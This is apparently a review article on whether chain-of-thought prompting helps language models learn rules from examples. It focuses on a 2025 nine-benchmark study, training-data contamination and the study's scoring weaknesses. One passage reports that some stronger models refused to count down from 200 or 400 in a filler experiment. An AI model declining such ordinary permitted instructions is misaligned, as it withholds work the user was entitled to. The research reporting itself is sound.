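# Does chain-of-thought reasoning help language models learn unfamiliar tasks from examples, and how does leaked training data distort the answer?

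## Learning from examples, with and without written reasoning

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. Chain-of-thought reasoning is text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. Both techniques spread quickly after 2020, and many people assumed that written reasoning would help with almost any problem that requires thought. In 2025, a comparison on nine benchmarks found that written reasoning made models worse at learning rules from examples. The significance of that finding depends on how models answer with and without written reasoning, and on whether the benchmarks were new to them.

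### Pretraining and in-context learning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights after each batch of predictions to make the next batch slightly better. Shorter rounds of training follow, and then the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

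Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested what GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could do in that fixed state. They put solved examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, added one unsolved input, and let the model continue the text. Each solved input-output pair in such a prompt is called a demonstration. GPT-3 could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use a new word in a sentence after a single definition.

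Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from pretraining. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found some evidence for recognition in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. When they replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random ones, the accuracy of 12 models barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models could not have learned the right answers from random ones, so they must already have had most of the skill. The demonstrations mainly supplied the possible labels, the kind of input to expect and the layout.

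### A task with one rule

Some tasks would be impossible if the answers in the examples were random. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), who ran the nine-benchmark comparison, studied such tasks in *The Curse of CoT* under the name pattern-based in-context learning. The prompt holds a set of demonstrations D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)}. One rule f, which a person could state in words, links every input to its output, so that yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The model then receives a new input x and must produce y = f(x) without being told f.

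The running example is an item from their List Functions benchmark with the rule "keep the elements after the first 0". The table shows its three demonstrations, its test input, and two wrong rules a solver might try.

| Input | Correct output | "Drop the first three elements" | "Keep the elements after the last 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] | [41, 0, 89] | [41, 0, 89] | [89] |
| [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] | [22] | [83, 0, 22] | [22] |
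| [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] | [53, 73] | [53, 73] | [53, 73] |
| Test: [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] | [53, 40, 93] | [21, 0, 53, 40, 93] | [53, 40, 93] |

Each wrong rule fits two of the three demonstrations and fails on the other. The test input contains only one 0, so a solver who wrongly settled on "after the last 0" would still answer correctly. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the solver found the right rule.

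Puzzles of this sort come from research on human learning. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested people on 100 list functions, with up to eleven examples of each. Nearly everyone worked out "repeat every element twice" within three examples. About half never worked out a function that returns the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.

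### Direct answering and chain-of-thought

In direct answering, the model gives its answer without first writing out any reasoning or stating the rule. It draws the answer from p(y | x, D), the probability of an output y given the new input x and the demonstrations D. On the list item, the first number after the opening bracket must already be right, so the model has to pick 53 from eight candidates using only what it computes internally before producing that number. It then copies 40 and 93 and closes the bracket.

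With chain-of-thought (CoT), the model first samples a rationale r, the text of its reasoning, from p(r | x, D). It then samples the answer from p(y | r, x, D), with the rationale now sitting in its context beside the demonstrations. Over all the rationales that the model might write, the chance of a given answer is

Σᵣ p(r | x, D) · p(y | r, x, D).

Chain-of-thought reasoning therefore raises accuracy when the rationales a model tends to write make the right answer more likely than it would be without a rationale, and lowers it when they make the right answer less likely.

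A good rationale for the list item has two parts, pattern inference and pattern execution. Inference means working out the rule from the demonstrations, which here includes rejecting "drop the first three" because the second demonstration contradicts it. Execution means applying the rule to the new input by finding the 0 in fifth place and copying what follows. Inference is the harder part for this item.

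A model can answer correctly after writing down a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues print a reply to this item from Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. The prompt also asked for a Python function, which their ordinary test does not. The model wrote that the rule picks out numbers according to whether they are smaller than the number before them. That rule fails on the first demonstration, where it would put 18 in the output. On the test input, the model's function returns [89, 21, 53, 40], but a few lines later the model gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93], which can't have come from carrying out the written rule.

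### Three things called chain-of-thought

The literature uses one name for three different arrangements, and results for one often do not carry over to another.

The simplest arrangement is a prompt that asks for reasoning, usually with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues introduced in 2022. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this generic sentence improves results on many benchmarks, though often by less than a prompt written for the task. Zheng and colleagues used this type of arrangement. Their CoT and direct prompts contain the same demonstrations, all without reasoning, and differ only in the closing instruction.

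In few-shot CoT, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. In a typical example from *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022), Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent, and the demonstration spells out that this makes 4 more and that 5 + 4 = 9. With such demonstrations, Google's PaLM-62B solved 27.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems, against 10.1% without the working. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the numbers in the working with Greek letters, the model still solved 25.7%, so it was hardly learning arithmetic from the demonstrations.

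Recent models mostly no longer benefit from worked demonstrations. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that these demonstrations gave strong models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series no advantage in mathematics over simply asking for reasoning. Part of the apparent advantage came from scoring scripts that took the last number in a reply as the answer and so misread replies in other layouts. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained. Worked demonstrations would also spoil a pattern-based test, because any honest working for the list item has to mention the 0, which reveals the rule.

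The last arrangement changes the model rather than the prompt. Reasoning models get extra training to write long reasoning before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach the right result. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The extra training changes what the rationales contain. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared seven families of models and found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses, against 3–15% for their ordinary counterparts. Planning was about equally common in both. On the list item, self-correction would let a model catch the mistake in "drop the first three" at the second demonstration.

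### What counts as a direct answer

Throughout, the CoT gain means accuracy with CoT minus accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points, so it is negative when reasoning hurts. Measuring it requires getting the model to answer directly, which can be difficult. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in writing anyway. They also tested 29 open models on grade-school maths. Even when told not to show any working under any circumstances, the models gave long answers a third of the time.

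Their remedy is to force the answer. The evaluator writes the opening of the model's reply and cuts the reply off after 16 tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, the CoT gain on competition mathematics was 2.7 points over the answers it gave when simply asked for them and 16.0 points over forced answers.

A rough formula links the two figures. If w is the share of requested answers that run long, and long answers score about as well as CoT answers, then the gain against requested answers is about (1 − w) times the gain against forced ones. Qwen4-Max had w = 0.79, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points against requested answers. The formula failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where long answers are often long names rather than reasoning. Where it holds, unwanted reasoning in the baseline shrinks a positive gain towards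 zero but cannot make it negative.

To get direct answers, Zheng and colleagues asked models to answer in a fixed format "without any explanation". Their prompt also contained demonstrations with bare answers, which probably helped. In Ariel and colleagues' tests on grade-school maths, five such demonstrations cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. Zheng and colleagues left models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 out of their main comparison because they do not support direct answering. Direct answering has since become harder to test, because the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

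### Where reasoning was expected to help

The best evidence before 2025 came from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. Their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question itself or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

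They also found that most of CoT's gain came from execution, meaning the step-by-step tracing of a calculation once the model has set the problem up. A Python interpreter or a logic solver did that part better than CoT.

Later work on models with a reasoning mode makes a similar distinction. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) lists algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that benefit from longer reasoning, and simple factual questions among those that do not. Reasoning hurts performance on some character-level tasks. For example, in *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with its reasoning mode on than off.

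These findings don't clearly predict whether CoT would help with the list item. One line of Python can express its rule exactly, so it resembles the symbolic tasks on which CoT helped most. But CoT helped on those tasks mainly by improving execution, and executing this rule only requires copying three numbers. The hard part is finding the rule, which school maths problems seldom require. The finding that CoT helps with symbolic work was therefore a weaker reason to expect a gain on pattern-based tasks than it may have seemed.

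### Unseen in what sense?

Zheng and colleagues describe most of their benchmarks as relatively out-of-distribution, or unlike the models' training data. "Out-of-distribution" can mean at least four things.

A task can be unfamiliar because its items are new. There are 10¹⁶ possible lists of eight numbers below 100, so a model has almost certainly never seen a particular test input unless someone published it. The rule may also be new. In MiniSCAN, a benchmark of invented words, "glaently" means "repeat the previous word three times", and no ordinary text gives the word that meaning. The steps may be familiar but their combination new, as in "keep the elements after the first 0, then sort them from largest to smallest". COGS tests models on new combinations by having them translate English sentences into an artificial language. Finally, the format may be new. RAVEN began as picture puzzles,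 and the version for language models turns the pictures into rows of symbols.

These differ considerably in difficulty. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh moved the dates in their worked demonstrations past the year 3000, PaLM-62B solved 44.5% of date questions, against 45.2% with ordinary dates, so new items alone barely lowered accuracy there. The list item is new in a similarly limited way. Its numbers are arbitrary, but cutting a list at the first occurrence of some marker is routine programming, and any model trained on a lot of code will have encountered it.

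Contamination is the presence of benchmark material in the training data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish test data contamination from task contamination, called item leakage and task exposure here. Item leakage means that the model trained on the test items themselves, answers included, as would happen if the pretraining crawl collected a website containing the List Functions file, with [53, 40, 93] beside its input. Task exposure means that the model saw only the task's rules or similar examples, such as a page of other solved list puzzles with the same rule. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, compare a model that has seen 3 school maths questions of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The next question may still take real reasoning for the first model, but for the second it can be closer to muscle memory.

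Both forms undermine a test of learning from examples. If the model already knows the task, the three demonstrations only indicate which known rule to use, instead of teaching it a new one. Min and colleagues' experiment with random answers suggests that demonstrations often work this way. The CoT gain on such a task compares two ways of retrieving something known, so it may be poor evidence of whether reasoning helps a model work out something unfamiliar. Li and Flanigan found signs that this matters in practice. Their 12 models beat the strategy of always choosing the most common label far more often on datasets published before the models' training data was collected than on later ones.

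New test items do not rule out earlier exposure to the task. Even if none of the test lists appeared in any corpus, a model that already knew the "after the first 0" operation from code would learn from the demonstrations only which operation to apply.

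## The nine-benchmark comparison of 2025

In April 2025, Zheng and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Nvidia posted results showing that direct answering beat CoT by an average of 5.10 points across nine benchmarks and 16 models. This went against the usual advice. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, still recommends CoT for tasks with strong symbolic, compositional or multi-step structure, though it also reports that CoT hurts performance on learning a grammar implicitly and on learning rules with exceptions.

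Zheng and colleagues published the paper that November in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. The preprint's abstract presented the result as conflicting with the general view that CoT improves reasoning, while the journal version's abstract limits the conflict to pattern-based in-context learning.

### Models and prompts

The 16 models came from six developers. Ten had publicly available weights and ranged from Mistral-7B, with 7 billion weights, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. The other six were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three of Google's Gemini models. The benchmarks contain 8,594 items in total. Zheng and colleagues left Google's two Gemma 2 models out of the ARC-AGI test because its prompts were too long for them.

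All models ran at temperature zero, so at each step a model output its most probable token. The CoT score on an item therefore depends on a single rationale rather than on the range of rationales the model might write.

The direct and CoT prompts differ in their closing instruction. Both call for a reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. The direct prompt specifies one field, "answer". The CoT prompt tells the model to reason first and specifies two fields, "reasoning" and then "answer", so the model writes its whole rationale before the answer.

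With everything else equal, a difference in accuracy must come from the request for reasoning or its effect on the reply. Any reasoning in the direct answers would only have made the loss from CoT look smaller than it was.

### What the model sees in each benchmark

Four of the benchmarks use symbols on a grid or in a row. The best known is ARC-AGI, from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, and the solver must also work out the size of the output grid.

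A language model reads these grids as text, row by row, rather than as pictures, so the parts of a vertical line are scattered through the prompt. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 puzzles of one type when the objects were horizontal and 1 of 50 when they were vertical.

Xu and colleagues built 1D-ARC to remove this difficulty. Each of its grids is a single row, and typical rules move a block three cells, recolour blocks by size, or delete stray cells. MiniARC instead simplifies the puzzles by limiting every grid to five rows and five columns. Its creators, Kim, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, invited 25 colleagues to spend four hours inventing puzzles (*Playgrounds for Abstraction and Reasoning*, 2022).

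RAVEN resembles the matrix questions in IQ tests, where the last picture in a three-by-three array is missing. In the text version, symbols stand for the attributes of each picture. A simplified example has two complete rows, 2 3 4 and 5 6 7, and an incomplete row, 1 2, whose missing entry is 3.

Another four benchmarks involve translation into an artificial language. SCAN turns commands into sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. MiniSCAN translates invented words, some of which stand for another word and some for an operation. Its 14 demonstrations include "synieusk zoully syneaum", which becomes "flauw hyaently flauw", and "synieusk thrioks syneaum", which becomes "hyaently flauw". A solver can work out from these that "zoully" places the second word between two copies of the first, and that "thrioks" swaps the words on either side of it.

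In COGS, the model translates an English sentence into a logical formula. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" represents an eating event with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. In SALT, which Zheng and colleagues had built for an earlier paper, the model translates English sentences into an artificial language where, as in MiniSCAN, some words signal a repetition or a change of order.

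The remaining benchmark is List Functions, the source of the running example. Its prompt includes a hint that a Python function links the inputs to the outputs.

### The average results

The table shows the models' average accuracy on each benchmark. The last column shows the lead of direct answering over CoT as a fraction of the CoT score.

| Benchmark | Items | Demonstrations | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) | Direct's lead relative to CoT |
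|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 835 | 2–10 | 10.01 | 7.50 | −2.51 | 33% |
| MiniARC | 149 | 2–8 | 17.11 | 10.36 | −6.75 | 65% |
| 1D-ARC | 901 | 3 | 41.30 | 34.93 | −6.37 | 18% |
| RAVEN | 1,259 | 2 | 17.25 | 7.37 | −9.88 | 134% |
| SCAN | 1,000 | 5–8 | 62.79 | 60.04 | −2.75 | 5% |
| MiniSCAN | 1,000 | 14 | 20.88 | 17.18 | −3.70 | 22% |
| COGS | 1,000 | 10 | 19.73 | 14.88 | −4.85 | 33% |
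| SALT | 1,200 | 4 | 37.72 | 34.15 | −3.57 | 10% |
| List Functions | 1,250 | 3 | 44.58 | 38.80 | −5.78 | 15% |

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning lowered average accuracy on all nine benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 126 of the 142 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and no model did better with CoT across its benchmarks overall. All 16 models lost accuracy on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, and 15 did on List Functions. SCAN, which the researchers suspected had leaked into training data, had the most exceptions, with four models that did not lose accuracy.

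So many losses in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, although the pairings are not independent because every model saw the same items. Individual results are less reliable. For example, MiniARC has only 149 puzzles, so the 2-point losses of three models there amount to three puzzles each.

The models could benefit from CoT on other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested two of the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 25 tasks. CoT raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 69% and Qwen's from 52% to 77%. On the nine pattern-based benchmarks, CoT lowered Llama's score by an average of 4.9 points and Qwen's by 6.1. The losses must come from these tasks, or from how the test presented and scored them.

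### Points and percentages

Zheng and colleagues report overall averages of 30.08% for direct answering and 24.98% for CoT. (Averaging the rows of the table gives slightly different figures because the published versions of three benchmark averages differ a little.) The gap is 5.10 points, so the models got about five more items right per 100 by answering directly. Dividing the gap by the CoT score gives the other headline figure, a 20.42% relative improvement from answering directly. Dividing it by the direct score gives 17.0%, so switching to CoT reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth.

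The same gap in points is a larger relative gap when scores are low. ARC-AGI and SCAN have similar gaps, 2.51 and 2.75 points, but the gap is a third of the CoT score on ARC-AGI and a twentieth on SCAN. For choosing a prompt, the gap in points matters most. The relative gap is better for judging how much of an existing ability CoT destroys, because a model that solves only 10% of puzzles cannot lose more than 10 points. But the relative gap is less stable, since a few puzzles can change it a lot when the CoT score is close to zero.

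The choice of denominator matters most when comparing types of task. Zheng and colleagues report a relative gap of 41.88% on the symbolic benchmarks (ARC-AGI, MiniARC, 1D-ARC and RAVEN) and 10.42% on the textual ones (SCAN, MiniSCAN, COGS and SALT). These percentages seem to have different denominators. Using the published averages, dividing direct answering's lead by the CoT score gives the symbolic figure, but only dividing it by the direct score gives the textual one. Dividing by the CoT score in both cases makes the textual gap 11.6%.

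That correction is small, and switching from percentages to points makes a bigger difference. In points, the gap is 6.3 on symbolic tasks and 3.7 on textual ones, a ratio of less than two to one, compared with four to one in percentages. RAVEN also accounts for much of the symbolic gap, because CoT more than halved the score there. Without RAVEN, the relative gap on symbolic tasks falls to about 30%.

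Symbolic tasks still had the larger losses by either measure, although they had gained the most from CoT in Sprague and colleagues' survey. The word "symbolic" evidently covers both tasks that CoT helps and tasks that it hurts.

### More demonstrations

COGS and List Functions allow the experimenter to choose the number of demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues varied it from 3 to 15, and direct answering's lead over CoT grew with more demonstrations.

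Extra examples helped the models more when they answered directly than when they used CoT. If two to four examples were too few for careful reasoning to help, 15 should have favoured CoT, because each additional example can rule out some wrong rules and so should help a model state the right one. A likely reason for the result is that a model can recognise a pattern internally without being able to state it, and that this recognition improves with each example.

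The experiment covers two of the nine benchmarks, with up to 15 demonstrations. It does not test whether the trend would continue with hundreds.

### ReAct and Tree-of-Thought

Zheng and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of reasoning, ReAct and Tree-of-Thought. Both did worse than plain CoT on all nine benchmarks.

| Prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Points behind direct answering | Direct's lead relative to this prompt | Average tokens written |
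|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 30.08 | – | – | – |
| CoT | 24.98 | 5.10 | 20.42% | 359 |
| ReAct | 22.07 | 8.02 | 36.34% | 454 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 20.44 | 9.64 | 47.17% | 602 |

ReAct was designed for models that use tools. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as looking something up, reads the result and continues. Here the model had no tools and nothing to look up. The prompt still asked for a thought, an action and an observation, so the model had to make up the observation, which on a list puzzle amounts to CoT with extra headings.

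In the original Tree-of-Thought method, a program collects several possible next steps, has the model rate them, drops the weak ones and goes back to an earlier point if a line of reasoning fails. Zheng and colleagues replaced this program with a single prompt in which the model imagines three experts who each write one step, share it, and leave the discussion if they realise they are wrong. One model writes all three parts in one pass, so each expert has already seen what the others wrote. Nothing outside the model checks a proposed rule against the demonstrations, although a short program could do so for a list puzzle.

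The researchers used single prompts so that every method would have one reply, which is a reasonable way to compare prompts, but their results provide little evidence about the full methods.

Some of the ReAct scores probably reflect unreadable replies rather than bad reasoning. The ReAct prompt first lays out a sequence that ends in a line headed "Final Answer", and then asks for a JSON object with different labels. If a model followed the first format and ignored the second, a script looking for JSON would find no answer. Mistral Small 3, a model with 24 billion weights, solved 47.50% of the 1D-ARC puzzles directly, 32.74% with CoT and none of the 901 with ReAct. Qwen2.5-72B scored 23.49% on MiniARC with direct answering and 0.67% with ReAct. A model that reasoned badly would probably still solve a few of the easier puzzles.

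### Weak points in the design

Unreadable replies could also have affected the plain CoT results. A rationale inside a JSON field can contain a line break or quotation mark that makes the whole object invalid, and a short direct answer is less likely to contain one. Scoring has misled researchers in this field before, as Cheng and colleagues found with mathematics. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested a prediction that CoT would lower accuracy on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. When answers were extracted correctly, CoT did not lower accuracy, and its gains ranged from 0.0 to 4.6 points.

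RAVEN has the largest gap and the most suspicious scores. Gemma 2 27B got 16.60% right with direct answering and 1.11% with CoT, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 11.12% to 0.56%. Bad reasoning or bad formatting could cause such drops, and the two cannot be distinguished from the averages. But formatting on RAVEN alone cannot explain the overall result, because a 4.5-point gap remains without RAVEN.

Under exact-match scoring, one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, and a typical ARC-AGI grid has about 90 cells. If a model placed each cell correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole grid right only 40% of the time. At 98% per cell, that falls to 16%. CoT could therefore lower scores on large grids by adding copying errors, even if the model were just as good at finding the rule. But this is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses, because the gap in points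 was smallest on ARC-AGI, where the outputs are longest, and largest on RAVEN, where the answer is a single entry.

The models also did poorly on most of the benchmarks, with or without CoT. On five of the nine, direct answering got about a fifth of the items right or fewer. Low scores on ARC-AGI were normal for models that read the grids as text. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that the best results in earlier tests were around 10–12%, against 84% for people on a subset of the puzzles. When both methods fail on most items, the comparison depends on a minority of items that are probably the easiest. These low scores show that CoT did not make the models good at hard puzzles, but they are weak evidence of how CoT affects a model that is competent at the task. List Functions, 1D-ARC and SALT are better evidence, because direct answering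 got between 38% and 45% of their items right. CoT lowered those scores by 3.6 to 6.4 points.

Each method had one wording, which did not always fit the task. COGS shares its instructions with the ARC-AGI family, so the prompt calls English sentences and logical formulas "grids/lists". The direct and CoT prompts share this flaw, but a misleading description might do more harm to a model that is trying to reason about it.

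An earlier experiment suggests that a different CoT prompt could have produced a different result. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy ARC-AGI puzzles, with and without step-by-step solutions to two other puzzles. Those two had different rules, so they did not give away the answer. With the worked solutions, GPT-4 solved one to five more puzzles in each of the four text formats used for the grids. GPT-3.5 did better in two formats and worse in two. The samples are small, and the prompt without worked solutions did not forbid reasoning, so the experiment does not cleanly measure the gain from CoT. But it shows that the grid format can matter as much as the request for reasoning. Without worked solutions, GPT-4 solved 5 puzzles when the grids were plain digits with nothing between them and 11 when the digits had a separator.

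Using a single rationale at temperature zero may also have put CoT at a disadvantage. Sampling several rationales and taking the most frequent answer is a common way to improve CoT, and it helps when a model often reasons correctly but not on its first attempt. Chollet allowed people and machines three attempts at each ARC-AGI test grid, whereas these models had one. Several samples could have helped direct answering too.

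None of these objections explains CoT's losses across nine such different benchmarks and six developers' models, so the basic finding is probably right for the models it covers. These were general-purpose chat models rather than reasoning models, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers used a generic instruction to make them reason. Under those conditions, a user with a pattern puzzle would usually have done better to ask for the answer alone, especially with a smaller model. The comparison tested only one wording per method, so it cannot show whether a carefully tuned CoT prompt could have closed a gap of five points.

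## How a written rationale changes the answer

The nine-benchmark comparison measures how much accuracy models lost with CoT but does not explain the loss. The length of a rationale might hurt accuracy by putting several hundred tokens between the demonstrations and the answer. Its content might also hurt, because a model that has written down a wrong rule may follow it. Zheng and colleagues ran four smaller experiments to separate these causes.

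Their explanation is that a model can reach an answer by two routes. On the explicit route, it writes down a rule and applies it. On the implicit route, it recognises the pattern without stating it. Direct answering uses only the implicit route. With CoT, in their view, both routes feed into the answer and both work badly, because models often write down the wrong rule and the long rationale weakens the implicit recognition.

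### Filler between the demonstrations and the answer

To test the effect of length alone, Zheng and colleagues had models write text unrelated to the puzzle before answering. In one version, the models recited 1, 2, 4 or 8 of Shakespeare's sonnets, at about 150 tokens each. In the other, they counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400, at about 3 tokens per number. The filler therefore ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens, compared with 150 to 500 for an ordinary rationale on these tasks. The experiment covered six models and three benchmarks, including MiniARC and COGS.

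Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where some of the stronger models refused to count down from 200 or 400. That exception fits the distance explanation, since when a model skips the countdown, its answer comes soon after the demonstrations.

The result shows that writing irrelevant text before an answer lowers accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the distance between the demonstrations and the answer is the cause, because filler changes other things too. Reciting a sonnet is a second task, and the model has to return to the puzzle afterwards. A countdown from 400 also fills the context with numbers, which may interfere with a numerical puzzle. Placing the same sonnets before the demonstrations would have added the same text without the distance, but the experiment had no such control.

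Distance can't fully explain the lower scores. On MiniARC and COGS, models scored higher after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer. Something in the content of the rationales must also have lowered the scores.

### Moving the rationale to the front

Zheng and colleagues next tested the effect of a rationale's content without the distance it normally puts between the demonstrations and the answer. They took a model's rationale for an item, placed it before the demonstrations in a new prompt, and asked the same model to answer directly. Because rationales often end by giving the answer, they first had GPT-4o mini remove the conclusion and keep the reasoning steps. Accuracy was well above ordinary CoT but below direct answering without a rationale.

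Zheng and colleagues take the recovery as evidence for the distance effect, since the demonstrations are right before the answer again. But the model may have ignored the text placed before the task, which would move its answers back towards its direct answers whatever the distance. The editing also removed wrong conclusions that the model might have copied. Testing the edited rationale in its usual place would have shown how much of the recovery came from the editing.

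The remaining shortfall is easier to interpret because the new prompt contained everything in the direct prompt plus the model's own reasoning. Models still did worse with the new prompt than with the direct one, so their reasoning about these puzzles was, on average, misleading or at least distracting.

### Finding a rule and applying it

A misleading rationale could state the wrong rule or misapply the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested these two steps separately on List Functions and MiniSCAN. For pattern inference, the model saw the demonstrations and had to state the rule, as a Python function on List Functions and in words on MiniSCAN. For pattern execution, the model received the correct rule and the test input and had to produce the output. In the running example, the execution prompt would include the rule "keep the elements after the first 0", so the model would only have to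 copy those elements. The six models did worse at inference than at execution on both benchmarks, although their execution was far from perfect.

Inference was scored more strictly than execution. An execution answer had to be right for one input, while on List Functions an inferred function had to match the true rule's output on every available input. Suppose a model infers the rule "keep the elements after the first single-digit number". This fits all three demonstrations and gives the right answer on the test input, but it fails on a list such as [7, 50, 0, 12]. The model would be marked wrong on inference even though its rule was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

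This kind of ambiguity can be large when there are few examples. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) measured it on arithmetic puzzles with hidden rules. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash turn the explanation for each wrong answer into a Python function, and gave credit if the function reproduced every example in the prompt and the tested model's answer. With one example, this credit raised GPT-5's accuracy by as much as 59 points. From 16 examples on, it added almost nothing. List Functions has three demonstrations per item, so some of the inference failures there probably came from rules that fit the examples but weren't the intended ones.

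*MATHEMAGIC* also tests inferring a rule separately from applying it, with far more examples. O'Brien and colleagues took short calculations from grade-school maths problems and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, such as adding a constant to every result, swapping the meanings of the operators, or reversing the digits of every number. With reversed digits, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, which the model must report as 223. A random seed generates each test set, so the exact questions cannot have leaked. The prompt either states the rule or gives up to 512 solved examples from which the model must work it out.

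Most models did better when given only the stated rule than when given only 512 examples. GPT-4o mini scored 71.4% with the rule and 47.3% with the examples, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 81.7% and 51.3%. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did better with the examples, scoring 87.7% compared with 83.7% with the rule. About a fifth of the questions have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, so a model that learned nothing from the examples would still score about 20%.

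Whether inferring or applying a rule is harder depends on the rule. With 512 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B solved 24.9% of the reversed-digit questions, and 85.3% when the prompt also stated the rule. For questions that required the result in another number base, stating the rule raised the score only from 36.0% to 43.6%. This difference may explain why earlier research by Kewei Cheng, Jingfeng Yang and others reached the opposite conclusion, that language models find applying rules harder than inferring them. The Decoder's *AI language models ace inductive reasoning but struggle with deductive tasks*, a news report on that work, lists calculation in unfamiliar number systems among the failures.

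Conflict with what the models already knew also contributed a lot to the poor inference scores in *MATHEMAGIC*. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the operators with letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4, Qwen2.5-72B scored 96.4% with only eight examples, 67.6 points higher than when familiar symbols swapped meanings. The models had more trouble giving up a familiar symbol's old meaning than working out what a new symbol meant. They also weren't dismissing the odd examples as mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B fell back on ordinary arithmetic in 14.5% of cases with 64 consistent examples, but in 44.5% when each example followed a different rule.

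A rule such as "keep the elements after the first 0" doesn't contradict anything a model knows, so the *MATHEMAGIC* scores probably overstate how hard inference is on List Functions. The scores also don't measure how much CoT helps, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in most of their tests. Their results support the narrower point that a model can reason in writing over hundreds of examples and still miss a rule it could have applied if told.

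### Right answers after wrong rules

If CoT meant only inferring a rule and then applying it, a model should get an item right about as often as it succeeds at both steps. Zheng and colleagues found that the two rates were close on List Functions. On MiniSCAN, models succeeded at both steps in 5.32% of cases, but their CoT answers were right in 16.65%. So at least two-thirds of the right answers were on items where the model had failed at least one step when the steps were tested separately.

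The MiniSCAN rules were written in words, which a program could not check, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge whether each rule was correct. Its verdicts matched human judges' verdicts 97.22% of the time. Even if every disagreement had been a correct rule that Qwen rejected, the rate of success at both steps would rise only to about 8%, still half the CoT score, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

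Some items, however, do not require the full rule. In the MiniSCAN case that Zheng and colleagues print, the input is "throds zoully throds thrioks throds glaently". Only "throds" has a direct translation, "gloiark", so the correct output is "gloiark" six times, whether or not the solver knows that "thrioks" swaps the words on either side of it. Qwen2.5-72B wrote that "thrioks" translates to "flauw" and that "zoully" only affects the order. Those rules would put a "flauw" in the middle of the output, but the model's final answer contained none, and Zheng and colleagues scored it as correct. The model needed only the right word and the right length.

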